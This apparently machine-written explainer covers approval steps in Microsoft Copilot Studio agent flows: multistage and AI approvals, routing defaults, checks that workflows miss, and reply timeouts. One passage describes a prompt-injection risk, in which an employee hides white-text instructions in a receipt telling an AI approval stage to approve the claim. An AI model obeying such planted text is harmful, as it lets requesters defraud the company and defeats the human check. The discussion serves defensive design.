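# Approval steps in AI agent workflows: Microsoft Copilot Studio agent flows and the limits of checks placed in a workflow

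## Agents, workflows and the places where a check can sit

An approval step is a point in an automated workflow where the run stops until a reviewer approves or rejects a request. The reviewer is usually a named person, though some products also let an AI model take that role. Companies used approval steps in software for purchase orders, leave requests and expense claims long before language models. It was fairly easy to tell what such a step covered because the software could only follow the route somebody had built, but it is harder to tell when a language model picks the route.

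### Agents and workflows

In an agent, a language model decides which tools to use, and in what order, to carry out a request. A tool is a function outside the model, such as one that sends an email or updates a record, and a tool call is a single request to run one. In a workflow, a person sets the steps in advance, including where the run can branch, and the software follows them each time.

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building both with little or no programming. Microsoft's main name for its fixed sequences is agent flows. According to Microsoft's *Flows overview*, an agent flow consists of a trigger and at least one action. The trigger may be a manual start, a schedule, or an event such as an incoming email. Actions include loops and conditions, calls to other services, AI steps that process a document or run a prompt, and "human in the loop" steps that ask someone for approval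 or information. Microsoft calls agent flows deterministic and says the same input always produces the same output.

A flow with an AI step can take different branches on the same input, even though the order of its steps is fixed. A language model may summarise the same invoice differently on two occasions, and if a later condition depends on the summary, the two runs can diverge. This can also affect approvals. If a flow asks a manager only when a model has classed a claim as unusual, the approval step is always there, but whether a given claim reaches it depends on the model.

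A Microsoft post on using agents and workflows together describes two ways to combine them. In the first, a workflow calls an agent for a step that needs judgement. For instance, a procurement workflow has an agent evaluate vendor proposals against company policy, then continues with the next step. Makers (Microsoft's word for people who build agents and flows) have been able to add such an "agent node" to an agent flow since March 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio*. In the second, an agent calls a workflow as a tool. For example, a customer service agent determines that a refund is due and calls a workflow that checks the business rules, reverses the payment and sends the confirmation.

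Whether a run reaches an approval depends partly on whether the workflow calls the agent or the agent calls the workflow. If the workflow calls the agent, the maker can put the approval after the agent's step, and every run that continues along that path will reach it. If the agent calls the workflow, an approval inside the workflow happens only when the agent makes the call. That call depends on the orchestrator, the part of a Copilot Studio agent that selects which tool, flow or knowledge source to use next. Microsoft tells makers to give the agent explicit instructions on when to use the workflow, so reaching the approval may depend on only a sentence or two of ordinary language.

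In an example from Microsoft's *Introducing agent flows*, an agent looks for anomalies in financial data and decides when to start a tax audit. It then passes the case to an agent flow, which collects the required documents, summarises them and obtains human approvals. The audit procedure is the same every time, but because the agent decides when to start it, the approvers never hear of anomalies that the agent passes over.

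### Copilot Studio and its changing names

Copilot Studio shares much of its underlying technology with Power Automate, Microsoft's older service for automating office tasks. Both work with other software through connectors, ready-made links to services such as Outlook and SharePoint or to third-party products. A maker can convert a Power Automate flow into an agent flow, which then uses Copilot Studio capacity instead of Power Automate billing. Microsoft offers no way to convert it back.

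Copilot Studio has had two versions since June 2026. Appleby (2026) announced the rebuilt version on 9 June in *Meet the new Copilot Studio*. According to Microsoft's *Classic vs. new agent experience*, makers in the classic version write topics, which are conversation paths with explicit triggers and branches. In the new version, they describe the agent in natural language, and the model's reasoning over those instructions drives what the agent does. Makers can switch between the two versions at any time but cannot move agents between them.

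The change affects approvals because a topic lets the maker script how a conversation reaches a particular flow. The nearest replacement is a skill, a set of written instructions that the orchestrator loads when it identifies them as relevant. *Copilot Studio's New Harness*, from the practitioner newsletter powerplatstack, advises testing a skill hard before relying on it for a tightly regulated conversation. But it also reports that triggers no longer sit inside the agent in the new version. An agent that starts work without a person asking now does so as a step in a workflow, which gives the maker an obvious place for an approval straight after that step.

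Accounts differ on when the rebuilt version was finished, but August is the better date. Collab365's *Microsoft rebuilds Copilot Studio for multi-step agents* described it in June as generally available, Microsoft's term for a full release as opposed to a preview. But powerplatstack recalls that Microsoft relabelled it a public preview within days, and the opening of a 3 August post in Microsoft's *Recent Blogs* refers to two months of previewing. Microsoft's *New and improved* announced general availability for the engine underneath, which the company then called the GitHub Copilot harness. A harness is the software between the model and the agent. It passes context to the model, runs the tool calls the model requests and returns the results. By late November 2026 Microsoft had renamed this one the Microsoft Copilot harness. The older standard harness remains in use, and agent flows run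 on it, according to the personal blog post *Copilot Studio harnesses* (Pentyala, 2026).

The word "workflow" also has a narrower sense in Microsoft's product. Agent flows use the original visual designer, while "workflows" use a redesigned one, according to Microsoft's *Edit and manage your agent flow or workflow in the designer*. Both designers produce the same general kind of process. Help Net Security's *Microsoft turns Copilot Studio into an AI agent control center* (2026) defines workflows as step-by-step processes that complete tasks in a deterministic way. Microsoft had opened the redesigned version to early release environments in May 2026, and its June documentation labelled it a public preview. The later announcement of general availability covered workflows as tools that an agent can call, not necessarily the designer itself. Microsoft does not intend preview features for production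 use, so a company that wants to build an approval in the new designer has reason to check its current status first.

### An expense claim, from message to payment

Suppose a company's employees claim expenses by writing to an agent in Microsoft Teams. A claim for a €640 hotel bill might go as follows.

1. The employee asks the agent for repayment and attaches the receipt.
2. The agent's language model reads the receipt, looks up the travel policy and asks the employee for a missing cost centre.
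3. The orchestrator picks a tool named "Reimburse expense", which is an agent flow, and passes it the employee's name, the amount, the cost centre and the receipt.
4. The flow compares the amount with a threshold of €500. The claim is higher, so the flow sends the employee's manager an approval request and waits.
5. The manager approves, and the flow sends a payment instruction to the finance system through a connector.
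6. The finance system looks up whether the account behind the connector may make payments, and pays.

The usual place for a check is step 4, as an approval step inside the workflow. The company could also put a check at the tool call in step 3, so that the agent stops before it runs "Reimburse expense" and asks a person to allow or deny the call (a tool-call approval). The last place is the permission in step 6. The account behind the connector might be allowed to pay any sum to anyone, or the finance system might hold every payment above €500 until a second person in the finance department releases it.

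Any of these would catch the hotel bill, but they give different results once the agent has another way to reach the finance system. Suppose that some months later the finance department wants the agent to reissue payments that bounced, and a maker gives it the payment connector as a separate tool. An employee writes that his €640 never arrived, though he never filed the claim. The orchestrator selects the payment connector as the better fit, and the agent sends the payment instruction without asking the manager for approval. Nobody has tampered with anything, and the approval step in "Reimburse expense" still works as its maker built it, but this payment does not go through that step.

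An approval step of this kind is a workflow-level gate, which checks only the runs that pass through its workflow. A permission-level gate sits at the tool or resource and checks every call that reaches it, whatever led to the call. It can allow the call, deny it or refer it to a person. The finance system's €500 rule is a permission-level gate, and it would have held back the "reissued" payment too.

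It would have done so only because the rule covers every account that can make payments. If the company had applied the limit only to the flow's account, and the new connector had signed in with a different one, the money would have gone out. The design of the check therefore has to consider which identity makes each call. Since July 2026, Copilot Studio has given every new agent its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's sign-in and access service, so that administrators can set access for each agent separately. However, a tool may still run on a person's sign-in details.

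Tool-call approval is harder to classify because it depends on where the setting applies. If the setting belongs to the tool and applies to every caller, it is a permission-level gate. If it belongs to one agent's use of the tool, it covers all of that agent's calls to the tool, whatever path the conversation took, but no calls from other agents or flows. In the example, an approval on "Reimburse expense" would not have covered calls to the payment connector, which is a different tool.

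The permission-level gate's own weakness is that it receives little information. The finance system gets an amount, a payee and an account, while the receipt and the travel policy stay with the flow and the manager. The person in finance who gets the release request can tell that €640 is plausible for a hotel, but would have to ask around to find out whether the trip took place.

Graebel, a Microsoft customer that organises employee relocations, uses a mixed route of this sort. According to Microsoft, its agent interprets emailed requests, validates them against business rules and operates Graebel's own order system through its screens. When needed, the agent escalates exceptions through workflows. Microsoft gives no details of any approvals, but if its description is accurate, an approval inside one of these workflows would cover only the exceptions. Ordinary orders would depend on the business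 rules and on what the agent's login permits in the order system.

### Why organisations want approvals

An approval takes time, so it is most useful where a mistake is hard to undo. Anyone can correct a wrong figure in a draft. A payment to the wrong account may come back only if the bank or the recipient cooperates, and nobody can reliably recall an email sent to a list of customers. Where an action is easy to reverse, checking a sample afterwards may work just as well. In the expense claim, nothing is hard to reverse until step 5, which is a reason to put the approval directly before the payment instruction. An approval at step 3 comes earlier than necessary, before the flow has looked up anything that might help the reviewer.

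Organisations also want somebody to answer for the decision later. Microsoft lists accountability among the benefits of agent flows, and says in its post on combining agents and workflows that a workflow provides an audit trail. An approval adds a person's name and a time to that trail. When an agent has read the receipt, filled in the claim and chosen the flow, the manager's approval may be the only recorded decision on that claim by a responsible person, although the record does not show that the manager opened the receipt.

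Separation of duties is a principle of financial control much older than any of this software. No one should be able to complete a transaction alone, and in particular, the person who requests a payment should not approve it. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, and a second person has a chance to notice an honest mistake.

The expense flow satisfies the rule only if the employee and the approver are different people. If the flow finds the approver by looking up who is in charge of the cost centre, a head of department who claims for her own hotel will receive her own request. The flow needs a condition that compares the two names and sends the request to someone else when they match.

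The agent prepares the claim on the employee's behalf, so letting the same agent approve it would amount to the requester approving the request. Copilot Studio's multistage approvals allow an AI model as a reviewer, and a second model is at least a separate check. Its independence is doubtful, though, if it reads the same text the employee gave the first, because wording that misleads one model may well mislead the other.

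Separation of duties also has to extend to the people who can change the flow. In Copilot Studio's designer, a maker can delete a step and then publish the flow as long as it contains no errors. Microsoft keeps a version history for agent flows, so the removal of an approval step can be traced. But a maker who files her own expenses through a flow she can edit is in effect both requester and approver, even if the approval request names someone else. She cannot change the limit in the finance system, provided that somebody else administers that system.

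## How an approval is built in a Copilot Studio agent flow

A maker adds an approval to an agent flow as a single action, "Run a multistage approval". When a run reaches this action, the flow sends the approval requests and waits for the outcome before it continues. Inside the action, the maker combines manual stages (decisions made by people), AI stages (decisions made by a language model) and conditions that route the request between stages. The action belongs to the Human in the loop connector, which also contains "Request for information", an action for requesting details from a person.

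The action was probably still a preview in mid-2026, although Microsoft had meant to finish it in 2025. According to Microsoft's release plan, the public preview began on 8 May 2025 under the name "advanced approvals". cloudscout.one's *MC1153440* (2025), an archived copy of a Microsoft notice to customers, gives 15 October 2025 as the date of general availability. According to a repost by the IT company itelio, Microsoft announced 28 October for the release of the AI stage, then postponed it without giving a new date. In March 2026, Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)* still labelled all of these features a preview. In May, the release plan still had no date for general availability, and Microsoft's plan for April to September 2026 did not list multistage or AI approvals.

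### Getting data into the approval

An approval gets data from the flow only through inputs that the maker creates. To create an input, the maker types a slash where the value should appear in the approval, then gives the input a type and a name. Manual stages and conditions use text, numbers and yes/no values, while AI stages also accept documents and images. Once the maker saves the approval, each input appears as an empty field on the action in the flow designer. The maker fills each field with a value from an earlier step.

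Microsoft's *Expense Claims Agent with Approvals (Human-in-the-Loop)*, a 45-minute training exercise, shows makers how to build an approval for expense claims. The employee fills in a form and uploads a receipt. The agent passes the date, amount, category, reason, receipt, name and email address to the flow, which fetches the company's expense policy from SharePoint. The amount goes into the approval twice, as text for the AI stage and as a number for a condition that sends claims above €300 to a manager.

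The condition checks only the amount the employee typed. If she enters €290 and uploads a receipt for €590, the condition compares 290 with 300 and the manager never gets the claim. The AI stage receives both the amount and the receipt, so the model might detect the difference. But the exercise gives it only four reasons to reject a claim: a date outside the policy's period, a category the policy does not allow, a missing or unclear receipt, and an exceeded limit. A maker would have to add a mismatch between the form and the receipt as a fifth.

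The number also has no currency attached. A company that reimburses claims in several currencies needs to convert the amounts to a single currency before they reach the condition, or the threshold will be far too high for some claims and too low for others.

### Manual stages

For a manual stage, the maker sets an approval type, a title, one or more approvers and the details of the request. With "First to respond", one answer from any approver decides the stage, so even if the maker names five managers, only one of them has to review the request. With "Everyone must approve", all the approvers have to agree.

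Approvers can answer in the Approvals app in Teams, in Outlook or in the Power Automate portal. Microsoft's reference page for the connector, *Human in the loop*, says that guests (outsiders with an account in the organisation's Microsoft system) cannot answer from Outlook and have to use the portal. Every request shows the name of the flow's creator, which Microsoft says prevents people from faking the sender. In an expense flow, the approver therefore learns who is claiming the money only if the creator includes the employee's name in the details.

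Multistage approvals do not support file attachments. The training exercise works around this for the AI stage by extracting the receipt's contents from the upload and passing them in as an input. The manager's request contains only the employee's name, the amount and the reason, so a manager who is meant to catch what the model missed has less information than the model had. The details field accepts Markdown formatting, so a maker can probably include a link to a stored copy of the receipt, though a manager in a hurry may not open it.

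### AI stages

For an AI stage, the maker writes instructions in ordinary language, adds the documents and values they refer to, and chooses a model. A test button runs the instructions on sample files. The model returns a decision to approve or reject, with a short rationale.

Microsoft's *FAQ for AI Approvals* listed four supported OpenAI models in February 2026: GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3. Companies can also use their own models from Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers. Microsoft's advice on which model to choose is inconsistent. The FAQ calls GPT-4.1 "typically ideal" for most approvals and describes o3 as slower, whereas the main documentation recommends o3 because accurate decisions matter so much. For most approvals o3 seems the better choice, since even a model that takes a minute is much faster than a manager who may not read the request for hours.

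Microsoft's guidance on writing the instructions mostly aims to leave less room for interpretation. For example, "within five business days of request date" is better than "Approve if the timeline is reasonable" because it gives the model a specific limit to check. The guidance also advises makers to refer to files by name, say what happens when a value exactly equals a threshold, and avoid phrases such as "this month", since the model may not have today's date. It recommends listing either reasons to approve or reasons to reject, because mixing them can produce contradictions.

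Microsoft doesn't specify whether the instructions should list reasons to approve or reasons to reject, but the choice affects claims that nobody foresaw. If the instructions contain only reasons to reject, as in the training exercise, the model will tend to approve anything the list does not cover. The FAQ warns that an AI stage might miss an expense that a person would find too high for the trip. With a list of reasons to approve, the model is more likely to reject an unusual claim. That protects the company's money better, but more employees would have honest claims rejected.

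The FAQ recommends a low "temperature", a setting that reduces random variation in a model's output, so that identical requests get the same decision. It still lists inconsistent outcomes on similar requests as a problem makers may meet. An AI stage does not learn from earlier decisions, so if managers keep overturning the same kind of approval, the model will keep granting it until someone changes the instructions.

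Receipts pose a further difficulty because they come from the person who wants the money. According to the FAQ, documents and images can contain hidden instructions that override the maker's own. An employee could, for example, add a line in white text telling the model to approve the claim. Microsoft runs a content safety service with protection against such attacks, but still lists hidden instructions among the risks that need extra care from the maker. That is a good reason not to let an AI stage be the only check on a document the requester supplied.

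Afterwards, anyone who was an approver can read the AI stage's decision and rationale in the history of the Power Automate approvals centre. The decision also appears in the prompt builder activity log, along with the text or document the model received. If an AI stage handled the claim alone, there was no approver to see the rationale in the history, so somebody has to check the log regularly. Microsoft suggests using it to track approval rates and look for errors.

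### Conditions and default routes

A condition compares an input with a value. The maker then chooses what happens if the condition is met and what happens if it is not. In either case, the request can continue to the next stage, move to a different stage, or end as approved or rejected. Where the maker changes nothing, Microsoft documents these defaults:

- When a stage approves the request, it continues to the next stage.
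- When a stage rejects the request, the approval ends as rejected.
- When an AI stage reaches no decision, the request continues to the next stage, just as it would after an approval.

The left side of a condition can hold only an input, and inputs take their values from the flow. A condition can therefore test the amount of a claim, but apparently not whether an earlier stage approved it. Routing after an AI stage depends instead on that stage's "Next step based on decision" settings, which makers should recheck whenever they add something later in the process. In the training exercise, makers return to the AI stage after building the rest and set "If approved" to "Continue", even though Microsoft documents "Continue" as the default.

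### Microsoft's $5,000 example

Microsoft's documentation puts these parts together in an approval for expenses:

1. An AI stage named "AI expense screening" checks the claim.
2. A condition compares the amount with $5,000. If the amount is not greater, the approval ends as approved.
3. For larger claims, the employee's manager decides.
4. A second AI stage, "AI budget verification", checks the budget and compliance with company rules.
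5. People in the finance department make the last decision. If they approve, the flow starts the payment.

A rejection at any stage ends the approval.

Suppose three employees claim $400, $4,000 and $8,000, and the model flags none of the claims. The $400 and $4,000 claims pass the screening and, because neither is greater than $5,000, are approved without a person seeing them. The $8,000 claim goes from the screening to the manager, then to the second AI stage and then to finance, so at least two people and two AI stages have to approve it.

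By setting the threshold, the company decides how much it will pay out on a model's approval alone. In this example, that is any single claim of $5,000 or less, and an employee can stay within the limit by splitting a larger claim.

Unlike approvals, rejections work the same way for any amount. If the screening rejects the $8,000 claim, the approval ends and the manager never hears of it. The second AI stage can also reject a claim the manager has approved. Microsoft's example has no way to appeal, so an employee whose claim was wrongly rejected would presumably have to file it again or find someone to complain to.

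### When the AI stage reaches no decision

An AI stage sometimes returns "Analysis failed" instead of a decision. According to Microsoft, common causes include contradictory instructions, off-topic instructions and missing information. In its example of a contradiction, the maker tells the model to approve expenses under $500 and reject those over $300, and an employee claims $400. Unreadable files can also cause a failure, so an employee may trigger one by submitting a blurry photo of the receipt.

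In the $5,000 example with the default settings, the screening reaches no decision on that $400 claim, so the claim continues to the condition. Because the amount is not greater than $5,000, the approval ends as approved. The flow can then pay the claim, although neither the model nor a person decided that it should.

This is an untested inference from the documentation. Microsoft says that a request without a decision continues to the next "stage", and a condition is not strictly a stage. The failed claim most likely still goes to the condition, because Microsoft uses the same wording for requests that an AI stage approves, and in the example those go to the condition. If Copilot Studio skipped the condition instead, the claim would go to the manager and no harm would follow.

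Microsoft describes the condition as letting a claim under $5,000 bypass the manager if the AI stage approves it, but the condition in the example compares only the amount. Microsoft almost certainly did not intend this.

The default does much less damage elsewhere in the process. If budget verification fails, the claim still goes to finance, where a person decides. An $8,000 claim with a failed screening still goes to the manager. The problem arises only where an AI stage is followed by a condition that can end the process with an approval.

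One remedy is to change the AI stage's "Next step based on decision" setting so that a claim with no decision goes straight to the manager. If that setting has no suitable option, the maker can move the manager's stage to directly after the screening and put the condition after it. Every claim the model does not reject then goes to the manager, which is safer but means many more reviews. The table compares the results, which are again inferred from the documented behaviour.

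| Routing after the AI screening | $400 claim, model approves | $400 claim, no decision | $8,000 claim, no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | Approved by the model alone | Approved, though nobody decided | Goes to the manager |
| "No decision" leads to the manager | Approved by the model alone | Goes to the manager | Goes to the manager |
| Manager's stage directly after the screening | Goes to the manager | Goes to the manager | Goes to the manager |

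Better instructions also make failures rarer. Microsoft advises makers to state what should happen when information is missing, for example that the model should reject a claim without an expense category. But this doesn't help with a contradiction the maker has overlooked, and a rejected claim still doesn't reach a person. The training exercise recommends testing both the automated and the manual path. The maker should also test a failure, perhaps by putting Microsoft's two contradictory rules into a test copy of the flow, submitting a $400 claim and following it to the end.

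### Who is in control

When it launched AI approvals, Microsoft wrote that AI handles routine decisions while "humans stay in control of the final outcome". A note in its documentation says the "Next step based on decision" settings ensure "that humans are always in control", but by default those settings let a claim without a decision continue.

In the $5,000 example, Microsoft's statement is wrong for any claim of $5,000 or less, and for any claim that an AI stage rejects. The notice that itelio reposted more accurately describes makers as the ones who "decide if approvals are automatic or if humans can veto them". The maker has this control while building the flow. A manager has control only over the requests that the maker's routing sends her, and she may not know that there are others.

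Microsoft's advice is more cautious than its launch post. Microsoft recommends making sure that highly sensitive requests, including those for financial transactions, legal decisions and personnel actions, reach a human stage. Its FAQ says that Microsoft did not design the system for decisions that affect health, safety, finances or legal status. But the same FAQ lists expense claims, purchase orders and invoices as intended uses, and suggests automatically approving claims under a certain amount.

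Perhaps Microsoft's warning about finances is meant for more serious decisions than expense claims, since the FAQ's examples include insurance claims and loan approvals. A wrong decision on a loan can change somebody's life, which is rarely true of a hotel bill. But paying an expense claim is still a financial transaction, so the advice, taken literally, would require a person to be involved in the $400 and $4,000 claims too, and in Microsoft's example nobody is.

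A company might reasonably disregard the advice when $400 is at stake, because a mistake costs little and checking a sample later would show whether mistakes are common. Disregarding it is harder to justify at $4,000. The feature doesn't require a $5,000 threshold, so a company that copies the example should at least replace that figure with a sum it can afford to lose.

### Asking for information

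An AI stage cannot request information missing from a claim, so makers can use the connector's other action, "Request for information", which Microsoft has offered as a preview since 31 July 2025. The flow emails a form to people the maker has chosen and pauses until one of them submits it. According to Microsoft's *Request information from human review*, the form can have fields for text, a yes or no, an email address, a whole number or a date. The maker can also provide a list of choices and make fields optional.

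Later steps in the flow can use each answer as a separate value. In one of Microsoft's examples, an assessor for an insurance claim enters the date, a summary and the amount of the damage, and the flow passes these to an AI approval. In an expense flow, the maker could put the action before the approval and ask the employee to list who attended a business dinner. An amount with cents may need a text field, since the number type takes only whole numbers.

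A multistage approval ends by default after a rejection, but a request for information continues to the next step whatever the answer. If a request for information asks "Should we pay this claim?" in a yes/no field and a manager answers "no", the flow will still pay the claim unless the maker has added a condition that checks her answer.

The flow uses only the first response it receives. If two assessors give different figures for the damage, it uses the one that arrives first. The flow sends requests only through Outlook, and only to people in the organisation's tenant (its account space in Microsoft's cloud). A supplier therefore cannot answer a question about its own invoice unless an employee passes the question on.

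Makers can also add "Request for information" directly to an agent as a tool, which is useful when the agent needs clarification in the middle of a task. But the agent may never call the tool, so it can't replace an approval step.

### Limits and what has changed

In the July 2025 version of Microsoft's *Advanced approvals in agent flows (preview)*, makers had to type input names in a special notation, which the slash menu has since replaced. Microsoft expected to add reminders and delegation over time, but the March 2026 documentation describes neither, so makers can't assume the action will remind an approver who doesn't respond.

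As of March 2026, the same person still cannot be the approver at two stages, and the flow fails if they are. This is easy to avoid when the maker types in fixed names, but harder when the flow looks up each employee's manager. If the head of finance always handles the finance review, the approval works for most employees, but the flow would fail on larger claims from her own staff because she is also their manager. The maker can avoid this by sending those claims to a different person at one of the stages.

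The rule does not stop people from approving their own claims, because it compares only the approvers with each other, not with the employee.

AI stages need Copilot Credits, the units in which Microsoft charges for Copilot Studio. If the environment (the separate workspace that holds the flow) has too few credits, the approval stalls. This is less financially risky for the company than "Analysis failed", because a stalled claim remains unpaid. But employees may not know that a lack of credits is delaying their claims, and may assume that their manager is slow.

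An approval may also fail when the person responding belongs to a different environment from the flow. An administrator can prevent this by adding the approver to the flow's environment. A request for information does not have this restriction because it goes through Outlook. The connector limits each flow to creating 50 approvals a minute, which matters mainly to companies that submit claims in large batches.

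The most troublesome limit is that a multistage approval does not carry over in working order when a maker imports the flow into another environment or shares it with a colleague, so somebody has to build it again. This is probably because the action in the flow refers to the approval process by an identifier, as the connector's reference page shows, while the process itself is stored elsewhere.

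Companies commonly build and test a flow in one environment and then move it to another for real use. Microsoft's FAQ recommends testing AI approvals thoroughly in a sandbox before going live. Because of this limit, employees use a second approval, built by hand after the tests. A maker who corrected the route for "Analysis failed" in the test version could easily forget to correct it again, and the flow would appear to work until the first unreadable receipt. The tests therefore need to be repeated in the environment where the flow will run.

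It is unclear whether the redesigned workflow designer includes multistage approvals. Microsoft documented "Request for information" for both designers in May 2026. Its documentation on multistage approvals says they are available "exclusively in agent flows", which use the original designer. That wording dates from 2025, before the new designer existed, so it does not show that the new designer lacks the action. Another notice reposted by itelio gave 3 August 2026 as the new designer's general availability date, though Microsoft's notices had also given firm dates for multistage and AI approvals. A maker can check by searching for "Run a multistage approval" in the new designer before building the rest of a process there.

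## How the flow waits for a person and tells the agent the result

When an employee files a claim in a chat, the agent waits for the flow to return the manager's decision. A flow can wait up to 30 days, but an agent normally times out after 100 seconds, and few managers answer that quickly. The maker therefore has to decide what the agent tells the employee in the meantime and how the employee will learn the manager's decision.

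### How the agent starts the flow

An agent can use a flow as a tool only if the flow begins with the trigger "When an agent calls the flow". The flow normally also contains the action "Respond to the agent", which sends back a result. According to Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents*, the orchestrator chooses a tool mainly by its description, but also uses its name and inputs.

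If the flow's description says only "Reimburses travel expenses", the orchestrator may not pick the flow for an employee who wants his money back for a client dinner, and the manager then receives no request. A flow created in the agent editor is called "Untitled" until the maker renames it, which gives the orchestrator even less information. If an agent has topics, the maker can avoid relying on the description by setting the flow to run only when a topic or another agent calls it directly.

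By default, the model also fills in the flow's inputs, under a setting named "Dynamically fill with AI". The agent looks for each value in the conversation and in the results of earlier tool calls. If it finds nothing suitable, it asks the employee. The manager who opens the approval request therefore reads the agent's account of the claim. Suppose the employee writes that the hotel cost €640 and that he had already received an advance of €200. The agent might enter 640 or 440. If it enters 440, the claim falls below the €500 threshold and the manager never sees it.

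The alternative setting, "Custom value", lets the maker supply a fixed value, a variable or a formula. It is the better choice for any value the flow uses for routing or payment, such as an amount the employee typed into a form. The model can still write the free text, such as the reason for the trip. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Auto-Approvals with a Human-in-the-Loop Flow*, recommends giving the reviewer the AI's interpretation and a link to the original request, so that she can compare them if something looks odd.

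### Pausing and resuming a run

A program can keep running while it waits a few seconds for an answer, but for a wait of several days, the platform has to pause the run and resume it later. Microsoft's *Building a Custom Human-in-the-Loop Experience for Copilot Studio Workflows* explains how this works, using a sample connector that collects approval requests on a web page. For the expense claim, the procedure is roughly as follows.

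1. The platform saves the state of the run, meaning the step it has reached and the values it has collected so far.
2. The flow creates a request with a title and the details of the claim. The request includes a callback address, a web address that the platform generates for this one run.
3. The approval service notifies the manager.
4. The run waits. The platform unloads it from memory, so it uses no computing resources and does not keep checking for an answer.
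5. The manager answers, and the approval service sends her answer to the callback address. The platform then loads the run again.
6. The flow branches according to the answer.
7. If the manager approved, the flow acts, in this case by sending the payment instruction.
8. The flow records who decided, when, and what it did afterwards.

Microsoft says the Teams action that posts a card and waits for a response uses the same mechanism. Multistage approvals probably work similarly.

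The record in step 8 needs separate storage because Power Automate keeps run history for only about a month. Bertram suggests writing one row per decision to a SharePoint list or a database. Each row would contain the original request, the AI's interpretation, the name of the person who decided, the time, and whether a rule or a person approved the claim.

A company that builds its own approval page has to protect the callback address. The address carries a digital signature but requires no sign-in, so anyone who obtains it can resume the flow and could presumably send an approval in the manager's name. Microsoft advises keeping the address on the server and never passing it to the approver's browser. The company also has to add its own check that the person answering is allowed to answer.

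Saving the state matters because the program that created the request may well stop before the answer arrives. Over several days, somebody may restart the server or install an update, and a program that held the claim only in memory would lose it. Microsoft's own sample keeps pending requests in memory, so a restart would erase the callback addresses, and the sample could not send the manager's answer back to its flow. The flows would survive the restart but keep waiting. Microsoft recommends a database for real use.

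Cloudflare, a company that runs other firms' software on its servers, offers a similar mechanism for programmers. In an expense example from Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, the code checks that the amount is greater than zero, reports that it is waiting, and calls `waitForApproval` with a limit of seven days. Cloudflare stores the waiting workflow separately from the agent, so the wait can last for months without the agent running. A call to approve or reject the workflow then resumes it from that point.

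The workflow may not restart immediately, though. If the customer's account has reached its limit on simultaneous workflows, Cloudflare queues the resumed one. A manager may therefore tell an employee that she has approved his claim while the workflow is still in the queue.

### The 100-second limit

In the simplest design, the maker puts "Respond to the agent" at the end of the flow, after the approval. The agent calls the flow synchronously, meaning it waits for the reply before it continues. If the reply takes more than 100 seconds, the call fails with the error "FlowActionTimedOut". Microsoft's *Combining Agent Flows with Agents* points out that, in a synchronous chat, this limit rules out both multistage approvals and requests for information.

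The flow may already have sent the approval request by the time the error appears. An employee who sees an error is likely to file his claim again, and the manager could then have two requests for the same hotel bill.

Microsoft is inconsistent about the length of the limit. Its list of error codes and *Create an agent flow as a tool* give 100 seconds, but *Speed up agent flow execution with express mode (preview)* gives two minutes. These may be two separate limits. Collab365 reports that Power Automate has its own 120-second limit on synchronous requests, so the agent may time out 20 seconds before Power Automate would. Planning for 100 seconds is safe in either case.

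Express mode speeds up some flows, but it does not help when a manager is slow to respond. A flow in this mode must finish within two minutes and cannot contain delays or webhook actions, which pause a flow until another system calls back. Microsoft's guide to combining flows with agents suggests using express mode to speed up the part before the reply. But saving a flow that also contains an approval will probably cause an error, because an approval waits for a callback too. According to itelio's repost of a Microsoft notice, express mode was due for general availability on 1 May 2026, though Microsoft's documentation still labelled it a preview in June.

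### Replying early and calling the agent again

The usual workaround is to move "Respond to the agent" before the approval. Steps after the reply can continue for as long as the run itself is allowed to last. Microsoft's version would handle the €640 hotel bill as follows.

1. The agent calls the flow and passes it the claim and the conversation ID, a code that identifies this chat.
2. The flow does any quick checks and replies within 100 seconds that the claim is waiting for approval.
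3. The agent passes this on to the employee, who can ask about something else or close the chat.
4. The flow sends the request to the manager and waits.
5. Two days later the manager approves, and the flow sends the payment instruction.
6. The flow calls the agent through an action named "Execute Agent", with the result and the same conversation ID.
7. The agent tells the employee that his manager has approved the claim.

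The second call starts a new session, and the conversation ID links it to the first. The agent may not have the details of the claim in this session, so the flow should send everything the message needs, including the amount, the date of the stay and any comment from the manager. The agent's instructions also have to cover both calls. Otherwise, the agent might treat "hotel bill, €640, approved" as a new claim and start the flow again.

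The flow makes the payment in step 5, before it calls the agent, because otherwise a language model would again be deciding whether to pay and how much. If the flow only reported the approval and the agent made the payment, a message that merely looked like an approval might be enough to get money out of the company. When the flow makes the payment, a mistake by the agent at the end gives the employee wrong information, but he still receives the right amount.

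### Asynchronous responses

Since May 2026, Copilot Studio has had a built-in way to send a late reply. According to Microsoft's *Asynchronous response support for agent flows*, the maker opens the settings of "Respond to the agent" and turns on "Asynchronous response". The reply can then stay at the end of the flow, after the approval. Once the flow finishes, it sends the result to the agent, which passes it on to the employee. The maker doesn't need "Execute Agent" or the conversation ID.

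The feature works only in environments on Microsoft's new infrastructure, and support for it varies by channel, the application in which people talk to the agent. As of late June 2026, Microsoft fully supported these late replies in Teams but not in Microsoft 365 Copilot or over the phone. Other channels might work, but Microsoft had not formally tested them. Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft limits async agent flow callbacks by channel* dates these limits to 16 June, a few weeks after the feature appeared, so a maker who built a flow in May may have missed them.

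Even in Teams, the employee may not get the result if he sends another message before the flow finishes. The flow still runs to the end, but in early June Microsoft wrote that the agent then responds "only to the user's latest request", which suggests that the result doesn't arrive afterwards. Later that month, Microsoft changed the wording to say that the agent answers the new message without waiting for the flow, which doesn't make clear whether the result arrives later.

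This is not rare when an approval takes two days, because an employee who uses the agent regularly will almost certainly write to it again before his manager answers. The flow should therefore also send him the decision by email or as a separate Teams message. That takes one extra step and works whatever happens to the chat.

### Whether the setting must be on or off

Some of Microsoft's other instructions say that "Asynchronous response" must be off. In early 2025, Microsoft's *Create a flow* warned that an agent might fail with error code 3000 if the setting was on. In June 2026, after the new feature had appeared, Microsoft still required makers to turn it off. Its guide to combining flows with agents adds that the flow will not show up as a tool the agent can call synchronously if the setting is on.

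The two sets of instructions most likely apply to different environments. Microsoft has been gradually moving environments to the new infrastructure, and the rule that the setting must be off is older than the move. A maker on the old infrastructure should leave the setting off and use the early reply, but on the new infrastructure she can turn it on as long as employees will use the agent in Teams.

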